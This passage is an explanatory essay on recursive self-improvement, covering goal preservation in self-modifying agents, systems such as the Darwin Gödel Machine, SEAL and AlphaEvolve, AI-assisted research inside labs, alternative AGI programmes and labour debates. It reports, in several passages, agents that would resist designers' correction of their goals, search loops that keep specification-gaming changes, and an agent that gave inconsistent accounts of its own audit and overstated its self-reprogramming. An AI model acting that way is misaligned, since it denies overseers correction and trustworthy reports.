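| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have afterwards | 6 | 10 | Changes its goal |
| Ignorant | By its current goal, assuming it will go on playing as before | 6 | 6 | Indifferent, so it may change by accident |
| Realistic | By its current goal, taking into account how the change will affect its play | 6 | 1 | Keeps its goal |

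A realistic agent can still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, but Everitt and colleagues proved that an optimal one makes only changes that are harmless by the standard of its original goal. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had shown only that some optimal way of acting leaves the agent unmodified. Similarly, the Gödel machine can replace its utility function only if the replacement scores better under the old one.

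The proof assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification would do, which is unlikely for a real system. It also doesn't rule out the chess program tampering with the software that reports its wins. Keeping a goal is harmful if the designers chose the wrong one, because a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. The agent may also stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers the reward it expects, so protecting a goal can make a system worse at learning. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes a simpler precaution in the AERA architecture, which is not allowed to rewrite the part of itself that manages motivations.

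### When rewriting harms learning

A system can also damage its ability to learn through changes that each look like an improvement. Wang and colleagues give the example of a program that learns to label points on a line as plus or minus. The program uses polynomials and can raise their degree whenever this seems useful.

With degree one, the label can change only once along the line. The program can then produce every possible labelling of two points, but it can't label three points plus, minus, plus. Its VC dimension, a standard measure of capacity, is therefore two. A degree of *d* gives a VC dimension of *d* + 1. With a degree of 19, the program can fit any labels on 20 examples perfectly, even random ones, so a perfect fit no longer shows that it has learned anything.

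Some learning programs come with a guarantee that a certain number of examples will be enough to get close to the best available rule, wherever the data come from. Wang and colleagues proved that a self-modifying learner keeps this guarantee if and only if the combined capacity of all the rules its modifications could lead to is limited. For example, a program that fits polynomials to data and keeps raising their degree can lose the guarantee even though every change improves its fit.

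Under one proposal, a system accepts a change only if it improves results on separate test data by more than a set margin and keeps the new rules within a capacity limit fixed in advance. The required improvement also limits the number of changes. If the true error rate starts at 30% and can't go below 10%, and each change must lower it by at least two points, the system can make at most ten changes.

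The theorem shows that a series of successful tests can't guarantee continued learning if the system can expand its own capacity without limit. It doesn't show that a system without these limits will get worse. It assumes that all the examples come independently from one unchanging source, and large neural networks often learn much better than worst-case theory predicts. The two conditions also fail if the system can rewrite them, and Wang and colleagues don't claim to have fully solved this problem.

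*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the same result to human oversight. People's corrections are also training data, and they are always scarce. A system that has expanded its capacity too far might obey each correction in the case where it was given without generalizing to similar cases.

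## Self-modification in working systems

A Gödel machine may rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. The self-modifying systems that people have built skip the proof. They make a change, test it and use the score to decide what to do next. Some change the code around a language model, some change the model's weights, and some change the software that trains models. AI companies also use their current models to help build the next ones, though it's debatable whether this is self-modification.

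### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a programming agent that edits its own harness. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, gave the first version a language model with frozen weights, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. One round of self-improvement works like this:

1. A fixed program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
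2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a programming benchmark and proposes one new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent tries a few benchmark tasks, and promising agents go on to try more.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it did worse than its parent. Otherwise the program discards it.

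After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, which tests changes to real software projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best Polyglot agent had scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search. A drop like this is expected when an agent is chosen for having the highest of many noisy scores. The SWE-bench score may also be a little too high, because it comes from a sample of the tasks.

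The new features were fairly ordinary, and a human engineer could have added any of them. The agent learned to view a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, and to replace one piece of text without rewriting everything around it. It also began making several attempts at a task and having a language model choose the best.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the search with parts of the method missing. In one comparison, the original agent made all the edits, instead of the improved agents. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. This is some of the most direct evidence for premise 3 of the route claim, because it separates the benefit of self-improvement from the benefit of trying many changes. The other comparison removed the archive, so each edit started from the latest version that still worked. A bad edit then made all later progress harder. With the archive, the search could recover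 from bad edits, and the best agent's ancestry included two drops in performance.

The method assumes that an agent with a higher benchmark score is also better at editing itself. This is plausible, since editing itself is a programming task, but code can pass a test without being good. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Notes* that software maintainers would reject about half of the SWE-bench solutions by recent agents that pass the tests. A loop that selects for passing tests could therefore fill an agent with code that maintainers would reject. Zhang and colleagues warn that such a loop could make a fault worse with each generation if the benchmark doesn't measure it.

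Some of the gains carried over to models and benchmarks that had played no part in the search.

| Test | First agent | Best agent from the search |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, after a search on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, after a search on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

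The second row is the most interesting because a newer model helped only in the improved harness. The search had used an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Replacing it with the newer one did not raise the score in the original harness (19.0% compared with 20.0%), but raised it from 50.0% to 59.5% in the improved harness. However, every test in the table is a programming test, and none measures whether the agent had become quicker at learning an unfamiliar kind of task, as premise 3 requires.

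One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost a significant amount in language model fees. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the agent would have kept improving in a longer run. They kept the language model's weights, the benchmark, and the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive unchanged. The agent could in principle rewrite a program for training its own language model, but they didn't try this because it would have taken too much computation.

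Later systems relax some of these restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform. Suppose agent A scores 40% and its descendants never pass 42%, while agent B scores 30% but has descendants that reach 55%. B was the better starting point despite its lower score. Judging agents by their descendants partly addresses the worry that a good programmer may not be a good self-improver. The survey also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working, without a separate search beforehand.

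Hyperagents makes the procedure for modifying the agent editable too, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits this approach with gains across different domains. If such gains turn out to be large, they would support premise 3 better than the Darwin Gödel Machine does, because a better procedure for self-modification could be useful for tasks other than programming.

### A model that writes its own lessons

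*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a language model helps change its own weights. The model writes a "self-edit", which contains training material and sometimes settings such as the learning rate. For example, after reading that a bridge opened in 1932 and closed for repairs forty years later, it might write "The bridge closed in 1972". The system then trains the model on this material and tests it. If the model does well, reinforcement learning makes similar self-edits more likely.

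One experiment tested the model on questions about passages from SQuAD, a reading test, without showing it the passages again. After the reinforcement learning, training the model on material it had written raised its share of correct answers from 33.5% to 47.0%, still less than half. This material also worked better than material written by GPT-4.1, which suggests that the model had learned to write in a form it could learn from.

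In SEAL, people kept control of most of the process. A self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, but *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that the model in SEAL chooses only its training data and a few settings. The rule for updating the weights from these choices is fixed.

The reward is based on performance on the current task, so it does not obviously discourage the loss of older knowledge. Catastrophic forgetting is therefore a serious risk. In Saka's experiments, training a model on new facts badly damaged its ability to do school mathematics.

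SEAL also needs a lot of computation for each passage, because it can only score a self-edit by training the model on it and testing the result. With 50 passages and five candidate self-edits for each, one round would take 250 small training runs. To use less computation, SEAL would need a way to judge a self-edit without training on it, much as a person can usually spot bad notes by rereading them.

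### Improving the machinery of training

AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, improves programs that its users choose. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as an evolutionary system with two main parts. A language model alters some of the better programs found so far, and an evaluator scores the results. The system keeps only correct programs with high scores for further changes.

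Those programs can be part of the systems used to build and run AI. The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists uses in scheduling work in data centres, designing circuits and speeding up matrix multiplication, the arithmetic that takes up much of a neural network's running time. A faster program for that arithmetic reduces the computing time needed to train the next model, which may then find faster programs.

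But each step in this loop can save only a limited amount of time. If one routine takes up 30% of a training run and AlphaEvolve finds a version that takes a fifth less time, the whole run becomes 6% shorter. Even a version that took no time would save only 30%. To keep making gains, the system would have to move on to other parts of the run, where someone would need to define a new problem and score.

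Defining a problem can be hard work. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) lists what a human programmer must supply: instructions, a starting program and the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, and found that the experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. They often discovered what they had forgotten to specify only when they saw the results.

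The method works on problems as different as pure mathematics and chip design, but each problem needs its own evaluator. The language model's weights stay the same, so success in one field doesn't make the model better at the next.

*CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that searches like AlphaEvolve's usually depend on very large models and a lot of computation, and presents an open-source alternative. CodeEvolve matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, and it got good results for the cost with open-weight models. A team may therefore not need the largest model available, although someone still had to pay to pretrain the smaller one.

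### Using AI to build the next AI

The largest experiments of this kind are taking place inside the AI companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee it, and how the company divides its computation. The paper's best-known result is that Anthropic's model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026.

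A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into a tree with 542 entries. Claude then investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated that contribution on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February. In August it collaborated on or led more than 90%, but it did none of the work with full autonomy.

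The obvious weakness is that Claude was rating Claude's work. If it underestimated how much people had contributed, it could easily rate a task one level too high, which is the difference between collaborating and leading. This seems less likely to explain the whole rise from under 1%, unless the ratings also became more generous in those six months. The figure also doesn't measure speed. If Claude leads a quarter of the work but people then spend longer checking it, the company may not get its next model any sooner.

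Udinmwen (2026) reports in TechRadar OpenAI's November finding that, without human help, its agents finish 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model. OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development. OpenAI's 46% and Anthropic's 26% don't show that OpenAI has automated more, because the first is a success rate on tasks of a certain length and the second is a share of all research work.

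METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, reports a small experiment on whether AI saves time. Participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

The 1.8-fold speedup compares a newer model with an older one on one task. Because both groups had AI, it doesn't show how much faster AI makes researchers. It also covers only human hours, not the cost of running the models.

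METR had practical reasons for not including a group without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that METR's first trial, in early 2025, found that AI made experienced programmers about 20% slower. When METR tried again, many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who benefited most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured benefit too small. Some programmers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

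METR has also studied a whole company, spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees, according to Lorica's (2026) summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. On a simple reading, if the pace went from 1 to 2, it would have been about 1.2 without that help.

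The estimate of the acceleration is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the information could help its competitors, which is believable.

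Work can speed up without continuing to accelerate. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If review takes a tenth of a project's time and AI cuts the rest to zero, the project becomes at most ten times faster. METR, however, found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Both findings can be true, because a bottleneck can slow a process long before it prevents further acceleration.

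The more basic limit may be judgement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published research from the original code and data. Models' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly perfect fifteen months later. But reproducing a known result doesn't test the judgement a researcher needs to choose what to study next, when the result isn't known in advance.

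AI models did much worse on METR's tests of work that is harder to check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. One task was to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step forward on tasks with checkable answers but unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully. Owen (2026), in Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, answers no, based on early evidence from a new test.

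### Whether a supervised training run counts

A change counts as self-modification only if the system itself decides to make it. The Darwin Gödel Machine meets this test for changes to its code, since the agent chooses and writes each new feature. SEAL meets it only in part, because the model decides what to learn from but not whether to learn. AlphaEvolve doesn't meet it when engineers choose the program, the score and what to do with the result.

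Training a new model at Anthropic or OpenAI is harder to classify. If one treats the company and its models as a single system, that system clearly changes itself, and its models now make a growing share of the changes. But by the same reasoning, a software company in 1995 was a self-modifying system, because its programmers used its own tools to write better ones. If "self-modification" covers ordinary engineering, premise 3 becomes almost impossible to deny and is no longer informative about how to build AGI.

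It's more informative to ask what would happen if the people did nothing. If a training run can't start without someone's approval, and that person sometimes refuses, people are making the decision. If they approve whatever the model proposes because they don't have time to check, their control is only nominal. Anthropic reports that its monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for another look, but only about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. These are safety checks rather than decisions about training, but the same shortage of time would affect both.

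By this standard, the companies' training runs in 2026 were mostly not self-modification. OpenAI's staff still set its research priorities, and none of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. This could change gradually, without any new invention, as people hand over decisions to AI systems one at a time.

Recursive self-improvement doesn't depend on the answer. In I. J. Good's argument, each machine designs a better successor, and the argument works just as well if a committee has to approve every design. Predictions of how fast AI will improve should therefore consider how much each model speeds up work on the next. But defending premise 3 requires evidence that a system became a better learner because it changed itself, and a training run that people planned doesn't provide it.

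### An alternative to scale or a way of spending it

None of the systems above is much like a small program that keeps improving itself without needing 100,000 processors, though supporters sometimes present self-modification as a route that needs less computing power than scale. The Darwin Gödel Machine starts from a large pretrained model, and Zhang and colleagues accept that this model's abilities limit what the system can do. AlphaEvolve and similar systems use computation to find better programs by trying a huge number of variants, which is the sort of search that Sutton recommends.

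Better base models also seem to find better improvements. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a forum post, models compete to train an image classifier as quickly as possible. Two older models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, got most of their gains by cutting training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75, while Fable introduced new ideas. But the title also ranks Fable first at "specification gaming", which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers didn't intend. A self-modifying system that kept every change that raised its score would keep changes of this kind too.

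FrontierML, a 2026 benchmark described in *Import AI 481* (Clark, 2026), measures how well agents turn money into trained models. It has 21 tasks in areas such as language, computer use and games. For each task, the agent gets a description, a few examples, 12 hours on an ordinary computer and a budget of $10, $50 or $200 for data and computation. It can adapt an existing model or train a new one, and in 28% of attempts the agents trained at least some new parts from scratch. In one task that involved generating screenshots, the best agent fine-tuned an image generator, while others had a language model write a program that drew the picture. The organisers test the result on hidden data that differs from the examples, so an agent can't do well just by memorising them.

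The scores below are average improvements over the 21 tasks.

| | $10 per task | $200 per task | Gain from the extra $190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researcher | 56.0 | 66.1 | 10.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.4 | 58.8 | 13.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 25.5 | 29.6 | 4.1 |

Opus 5.5 builds or adapts another model for each task, and its own weights don't change. Clark presents this as AI systems spending money to improve themselves, but it would be self-modification only if Opus then replaced part of itself with the resulting model.

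More money helped every agent, but it helped Opus more than three times as much as it helped Kimi, the best model with downloadable weights. An agent has to be good at research before a larger budget helps it much. Similarly, the algorithms that Gundlach and colleagues studied were far more useful at large scale than at small scale.

The human researcher's results support the other side of the argument. With $10 per task, the researcher did almost as well as Opus did with $200, so knowing what to try was worth nearly a twentyfold difference in budget. Human expertise also costs money. METR (2026) estimates that in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly, each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. An agent that chose its experiments as well as a good researcher could save a great deal of both labour and computation. But Opus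 acquired its current skill in training, and its work on one FrontierML task does not make it more skilled at the next.

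## Research programmes that put adaptability first

The Darwin Gödel Machine and SEAL both start from a large pretrained model, which some researchers think is the wrong place to start. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, describes the "core AGI hypothesis", which most of the older AGI community shares. According to this hypothesis, building a mind with broad scope and strong generalisation is a different kind of job from building a narrow system. Goertzel counted the language models of 2023 as narrow, or "closed-scope", even though they covered much of what people had put on the internet. He concluded that improving them incrementally would not lead to human-level AGI with any realistic amount of computation, though they might become parts of a larger system.

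### Hyperon

Goertzel has been trying to build that larger system since the 1990s. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes the current version, which connects logical reasoning, neural networks and other methods to a shared store of knowledge called Atomspace. Atomspace is a metagraph, a graph in which a link can point to another link as well as to an item. For example, one link might record that Tweety is a bird, and a second link, attached to the first, might record that Anna doubts it.

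*Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021) explains that programs in Hyperon's language, MeTTa, are stored with the system's other knowledge in the metagraph, which they can search and rewrite. Suppose one entry is the rule "if X is a bird, X can fly", and another is a program that looks for rules whose predictions have failed. After the system encounters a penguin, the program can find the rule just as it would find a fact, and replace it with one that excludes penguins. The program could rewrite itself in the same way. This makes self-modification easy, but the system still has to work out which changes are worth making.

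By 2026 people could talk to a simple version. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel describes OmegaClaw, a kind of agent that uses ordinary language models for conversation and Atomspace for memory. His evidence for its promise is a dialogue with one such agent, Max Botnick, about a mathematical paper on honesty that Goertzel had written with the help of language models. The agent objected that a system can't penalise dishonesty it can't detect. It cited an audit of seven of its own beliefs, in which it had missed every exaggeration and a colleague had caught some. Goertzel agreed and added a theorem to the paper showing that no penalty for dishonesty, however large, will help if audits expose none of the hidden contradictions between a system's beliefs.

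The objection was a good one, but the agent's evidence is shaky. It first wrote that five of the seven beliefs were exaggerated and that only an outside challenge had revealed this. Later it wrote that the colleague had caught two of the seven, and used that figure to estimate a quantity in the theorem. Goertzel doesn't comment on the difference. He also says the agent reprogrammed itself as a result, but when he asked a few days later, it answered that the auditing code was written and not yet running in its main loop. Since a language model produced the conversation, a single dialogue can't show how much Hyperon contributed.

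*Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, which Goertzel wrote just after the AGI-26 conference, sets out his next and more systematic plan. Groups of OmegaClaw agents would take one mechanism at a time from the research literature, build it, test it and keep it only if it helps. One difficulty is that a set of twenty mechanisms might work well only when all twenty are present. Goertzel answers that a good component should improve something even by itself. Slow deliberation, for example, helps with hard problems even though it makes easy ones take longer. Without a rule like this, supporters could blame every failure on a missing component. Goertzel accepts that nobody has yet demonstrated the rapid progress he hopes for.

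### NARS and AERA

Pei Wang's NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, puts into practice his idea of intelligence as adaptation with too little knowledge and time. "Non-axiomatic" means that every belief the system learns stays open to revision. Each belief carries two numbers, a frequency and a confidence. With *w* pieces of evidence, of which *w*⁺ are favourable,

frequency = *w*⁺ ÷ *w*, and confidence = *w* ÷ (*w* + 1).

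If NARS has seen four swans and three were white, "swans are white" has a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.8. After six more white swans, the frequency is 0.9 and the confidence about 0.91. The confidence never reaches 1, so new evidence can always change the belief. Because time is limited, NARS divides its processing time among many questions according to their priority, and gives the best answer it has found when someone needs one.

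NARS keeps its rules of inference mostly fixed, so any success would be evidence for adaptability but not for self-modification. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025), a sympathetic survey, describes NARS as learning step by step in real time but gives no test scores for NARS, Hyperon or AERA. In newer work, Max Botnick also uses Wang's logic to revise beliefs.

AERA, by contrast, reprograms itself as it runs. Nivel and colleagues give it a "seed", a small amount of initial code, and the system builds the rest from experience. It keeps adding small models of how things behave and deleting those that perform badly. For example, it might delete a model that predicts a released cup will float and keep one that predicts it will fall. It also models itself, so when computing power runs short it can predict which goals it will miss and change its priorities. Learning,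 planning and attention all run at the same time, because the world keeps changing while the system learns.

The AERA prototype learned to hold a real-time conversation with people, using more than words, by observing such conversations. This was an impressive result for 2013, and AERA is one of the clearest examples of self-modification in this field because the system itself selects which of its programs to keep. But the design lets engineers supply ready-made parts for jobs such as speech recognition. Nivel and colleagues also wanted to build systems that learn many unknown tasks in many unknown environments, and learning one task is weak evidence of that ability.

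### Program synthesis and world models

François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the company Ndea to pursue program synthesis, in which a system searches for a program that reproduces some examples. Suppose the examples turn 1 into 3, 2 into 5 and 3 into 7. "Add 2" fits only the first, while "double it and add 1" fits all three, so a few examples can be enough to identify a program. The search is difficult because there are so many candidates. With 50 possible operations, there are about 10¹⁷ programs of ten steps. Ndea proposes using a neural network to guide the search. If the network could narrow the choice to three operations at each step, only 59,049 programs would remain.

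Case and Danger's program, AlexNot, uses search without a neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. A related version rediscovered known differential equations from sparse, noisy data, so the method isn't confined to grids. When they combined AlexNot with the neural system that had won the previous year's competition, the combination scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. Case and Danger don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI, and their results fit Ndea's plan to combine search with neural networks.

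Goldfeder and colleagues, who proposed Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, favour world models. A world model predicts the results of an action, so a system can compare several plans before it acts, even when the goal is new. Goldfeder and colleagues think the model should predict a compact description of a scene rather than every pixel. To predict where a car will be in two seconds, a system needs the car's position and speed, not the movement of each leaf on the trees behind it. The Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) does this by converting parts of a scene into lists of numbers and learning to predict one list from another.

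Their position paper reports no new experiments, but it cites some strong earlier results. One is MuZero, which mastered Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by planning with a model it had learned. MuZero combines learning and search, as Richard Sutton recommends, and Goldfeder and colleagues say they accept his Bitter Lesson. The self-supervised learning they favour, in which the right answers come from the data itself, is also how GPT models learn from text. Much of their disagreement with the language model companies is therefore about what a model should predict rather than whether to scale it up.

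They also argue that language models' errors compound as an answer gets longer. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of an error-free answer is 37% for a hundred tokens and about 0.004% for a thousand. But this matters only if a model can't recover from its mistakes, and models that test and fix their own code often can. A world model that predicts a thousand steps ahead would face the same problem.

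### Bennett's three strategies

Bennett offers a way to compare these programmes. He defines intelligence as adaptability, including how little data and energy a system needs, and AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. He then distinguishes three strategies:

- Scale-maxing uses as much computation, data and model size as possible.
- Simp-maxing chooses the simplest description that fits, as AIXI does.
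- W-maxing chooses the weakest constraint on behaviour that still meets the requirements.

The last two sound alike but can lead to different choices. Suppose a robot has to reach a kitchen. Doors 1, 2 and 3 lead there, and door 4 leads to the cellar.

| Rule | Words | Doors allowed | Always reaches the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use door 1 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Use any door except door 4 | 6 | 3 | Yes |
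| Use any door | 3 | 4 | No |

Simp-maxing picks the first rule because it is the shortest that works. W-maxing picks the second because it rules out the least while still getting the robot to the kitchen. If door 1 jams, the first rule fails, but the second still lets the robot use the other two doors.

Bennett objects that simplicity depends on the language. If the language had a single word for the three good doors, the second rule would be as short as the first, but it would still allow the same behaviour. His own strategy doesn't completely escape this problem, because he also measures weakness relative to a given language, and the number of behaviours a rule allows depends on what counts as a separate behaviour.

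Bennett reports that w-maxing generalised 110% to 500% better than simp-maxing in experiments on binary arithmetic. If simp-maxing had generalised correctly in 10% of cases, for example, w-maxing would have done so in 21% to 60%. Binary arithmetic is simple enough for a program to compare all the possible rules, but a language model has far too many possible behaviours for that. W-maxing also involves handing control to lower levels, much as living cells organise themselves without instructions from the brain. Bennett accepts that finding suitable hardware for this would take trial and error.

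Bennett concludes that AGI will combine all three strategies. He grants that scale will eventually work, but adds that "eventually is doing all the work in that sentence". He also wrote that scaled-up models such as GPT-4 will always struggle with novelty, which is hard to reconcile with Astra's results on unfamiliar puzzles. He could answer that Astra isn't purely a product of scale, since he already classed OpenAI's o3 as a hybrid of approximation and structured reasoning. If so, his prediction has held up well, but the large companies built the combination.

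### What Goertzel and Bach say is missing

The two AGI pioneers whom Musser interviewed in September 2026 made rather different complaints. Joscha Bach objected to how inefficient models are, both in the amount they need to read and in the computing power they use for even the simplest query. Bennett also thinks data and energy efficiency are now the main bottlenecks, and Astra's cost of about $340 per game on ARC-AGI-3 gives this view some support. But Bach was describing the system he would like to see, and no programme described here has produced one that is smaller than Astra and learns better across many subjects.

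Goertzel complained that Astra lacks a creative spark, but he told the Future of Life Institute podcast that language models could take over about 95% of human jobs, because most jobs don't need fundamental creativity. In his 2023 paper, he reasons that people keep inventing tasks that nobody could do a century ago, whereas a model trained on the internet is tied to what people knew when its training text was collected.

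The mathematics of 2026 makes that view hard to maintain, at least for proofs. In November, two months after Goertzel's remark about Astra, Levent Alpöge used a different model, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and no text on the internet contained that proof. Goertzel could still say that people chose the problem, and that inventing a new field takes more creativity than settling an old question. This distinction is reasonable, but very few people meet the standard it sets.

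In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates symbolic models of the world, an approach he had advocated for nearly a decade. He warned that nobody outside OpenAI knows how robust the ability is, and expected many failures on open-ended tasks in the real world. If Marcus is right about what Astra does, large models may learn to use symbols in ways that resemble what Goertzel and Wang build by hand, so the ideas behind these programmes may succeed even if the programmes don't.

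### The missing comparison

The main objection to the programmes is that they have produced few results on tests that are also used to evaluate other systems. A design can seem right for decades without working, and Goertzel himself notes the wide gap between a component that works in a small trial and one that works at scale.

Supporters can reply that these programmes have had a tiny fraction of their rivals' funding. Astra's training run used more than 100,000 processors, while Patrick Hammer wrote the first version of OmegaClaw alone, in a couple of hundred lines of MeTTa. Supporters can also say that the usual tests suit their rivals, and Goertzel distrusts benchmarks because developers learn to game them.

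The point about money is stronger than the point about tests. Lack of money could easily explain why Hyperon has no system as broad as Astra. It doesn't explain the missing scores on small puzzles, since Case and Danger got theirs for a fraction of a cent each. Chollet designed ARC to reward learning instead of stored knowledge, so it should suit these programmes better than almost any other test. But ARC doesn't measure what a system retains over months, which is a large part of what NARS and AERA are for.

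A fair comparison would give each side the same total budget for computation and human labour, then test both on tasks invented after the systems were finished. It should measure how fast they learn, what they remember and what they can reuse elsewhere. It would also need to be repeated at several budgets. Suppose one system scores 30% for $1,000 and 35% for $1 million, while another scores 10% and 80% at the same budgets. The first does better at $1,000, but the second is the better route to AGI. Gundlach and colleagues similarly found that the transformer's advantage over older networks grew with scale.

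Pretraining is the hardest cost to assign. If a model costs $1 billion to train and then does ten billion tasks, training adds ten cents to the cost of each task. That figure is right for a customer choosing between two products, but someone asking whether general intelligence required that spending has to count the full $1 billion.

The 2026 ARC competition is a partial comparison of this kind, because it limits the hardware on which entries run. On its ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, Frieder's system, which is built around a large pretrained language model, scored more than twice as high as AlexNot and its neural partner, even though the test is meant to reward learning. The two entries used similar amounts of compute to run, but the contest doesn't count the compute used to pretrain the language model.

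Goertzel's plan includes an experiment that wouldn't require a large company's budget. He wants to test each new mechanism against the same system without it, and to count computation, money and the time people spend helping. Applied to OmegaClaw, this could mean running the same language model once with Atomspace and once with an ordinary file of notes, using equal resources. If Atomspace made no difference, the case for Hyperon would be much weaker. When Goertzel wrote the proposal, his team had specified the tests but not yet built them.

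## The claim that labs aim at replacing workers

One explanation for the gap in funding between these programmes and the large labs is that investors want a replacement for workers, not a machine that learns. This is the first premise of the aim claim, and it can mean three things:

- Intention: the people who run the labs want AI to replace workers.
- Incentive: customers and investors reward the labs for replacing workers, whatever the labs themselves want.
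- Training: the labs train their models largely on tasks from people's jobs.

Any one of these could be true without the others. A lab might train a model on bookkeeping because a program can easily check whether the books balance, without planning to replace bookkeepers. A lab whose founders mainly want to cure diseases might earn most of its money from companies that are cutting staff. And a founder who wants to automate every office might spend the training budget on mathematics, believing that a model that can prove theorems will soon learn to process invoices.

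The best evidence of what labs intend would be what their leaders write to each other, and which product they choose when one would help workers and another would replace them. Contracts, prices and sales are evidence of the labs' incentives. To judge what a lab trains its models to do, we would need a list of the training tasks and the amount of computation spent on each.

Aiming at a result is also different from accepting it. A surgeon who amputates a leg expects the patient to have trouble walking but doesn't operate for that reason. Similarly, a lab might expect its product to put people out of work without wanting that to happen. One test is whether the lab would be disappointed if all its customers used AI to get more done and nobody lost a job.

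### The critics' case

The best-known critic is the Nobel laureate economist Daron Acemoglu. In the *Nature* article *Why we must stop talking about artificial general intelligence* (2026), he calls on developers to stop racing to replace people and instead build tools that strengthen human expertise.

*Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) gives the longer version of the argument. It calls a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills more valuable. In its examples, a robot that installs cables makes an electrician's training worth less, while fibre optics made it worth more because someone had to learn to install them. An electric cable stripper could have either effect, since it makes electricians faster but may lower the price of their work. The paper therefore counts only technologies that create new tasks as unambiguously pro-worker. At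 a Hamilton Project event, Acemoglu said that AI could create many new tasks but that "this is not the direction that AI is going".

This is a demanding standard. The economist Joshua Gans objects that most people would also call a technology good for workers if it made them better at their current jobs or let them take on more expert ones. Much existing AI would meet that looser standard, including an assistant that helps a programmer work twice as fast.

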